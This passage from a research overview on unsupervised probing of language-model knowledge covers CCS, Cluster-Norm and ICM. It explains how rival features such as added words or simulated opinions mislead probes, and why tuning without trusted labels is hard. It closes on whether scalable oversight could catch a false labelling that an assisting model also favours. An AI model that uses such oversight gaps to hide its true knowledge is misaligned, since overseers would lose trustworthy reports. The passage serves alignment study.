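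Canavan and colleagues conclude that both approaches sometimes help but neither is reliable. A developer without golden labels also wouldn't know whether a new dataset was more like LIAR or Civil Comments.

### Removing a rival from the model's activity

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier method that tried to remove salient rival features before training the probe. Farquhar and colleagues had already shown that added words such as "Banana" could mislead CCS.

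The added word appears in both versions of a question, so it should cancel when the probe compares them. But a language model may represent the combination of "Banana" and "positive" separately from either word, and that combination doesn't cancel because it appears in only one version.

Cluster-Norm first averages the model's activity over the two versions of each question. Truth has opposite effects on the two versions, so it should mostly cancel out in this average, while the effect of the added word remains. The method then groups questions with similar averages and normalises each group separately, which removes the effect of combining the word with an answer. The results below are for a model with 7 billion parameters.

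| Rival added to film reviews | CCS | Direction of greatest variation | Probe trained on golden labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 53% → 77% | 51% → 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56% → 77% | 68% → 69% | 85% |

Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating. They also couldn't reproduce the experiment in which CCS picked up Alice's wrong answers about companies. On three models, CCS gave accurate answers with or without Cluster-Norm, so this failure may not be common.

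Canavan and colleagues later tried Cluster-Norm on maths problems that included a professor's opinion, and found no appreciable improvement for either kind of probe. One possible explanation is that the questions did not form clear groups according to which solution the professor favoured, because the professor gave a different number in each problem.

Popular opinion is a deeper problem for this method. People who believe a statement usually reject its negation, so popular opinion, like truth, has opposite effects on the two versions, and the averaging step would protect it too.

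### Tuning without golden labels

Another approach is to limit how thoroughly the search optimises. Besides stopping early and keeping the temperature moderate, Qiu and colleagues suggest labelling fewer items. Each could help if accuracy peaks before coherence does. In the earlier example of a noisy truth and a slightly more predictable falsehood, the truth was more coherent until the dataset reached about 210 items.

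The difficulty is knowing where to stop. Qiu and colleagues propose ternary search, which compares two settings, discards part of the range beyond the worse one and repeats. They recommend it "assuming the ability to evaluate desired properties", such as accuracy, but a developer without golden labels lacks that ability.

A small set of trusted labels may not be enough for this. At an accuracy of 35%, detecting a difference of 2 percentage points between two settings would take about 4,500 labels per setting, if each is tested on a separate sample and the difference must be at least two standard errors. Testing both settings on the same items would usually take fewer. A developer who had thousands of trusted labels could also just train on them.

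Choosing the number of items has the same problem. Qiu and colleagues recommend using roughly as many items as the model saw relevant labelled examples in earlier training. Their formula for the best number depends on the model's error rate and the coherence of the true labels, neither of which the developer knows. They warn that a dataset on a narrow topic can easily contain too many items, and that the effect on accuracy has no upper limit.

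Some settings can be chosen without golden labels for the target task. Wen and colleagues adjusted the weight $\alpha$ in ICM's score according to the speed of the search, without using validation data. This is fair, but a faster search isn't necessarily more accurate. Canavan and colleagues chose which layer of the model to probe by testing CCS on ordinary maths problems, then used that layer on their harder datasets. This is possible whenever a related task has labels, but the best setting may differ between tasks. Relying on related data can also lower performance. The detectors of false agreement, for example, did 7 to 18 points worse when trained on related datasets instead of the target dataset.

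Wen and colleagues expect people will still have to check whether a model has understood the intended concept. They suggest scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate work that is too difficult for them to judge alone. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would expose a false labelling that the assisting model also favours.
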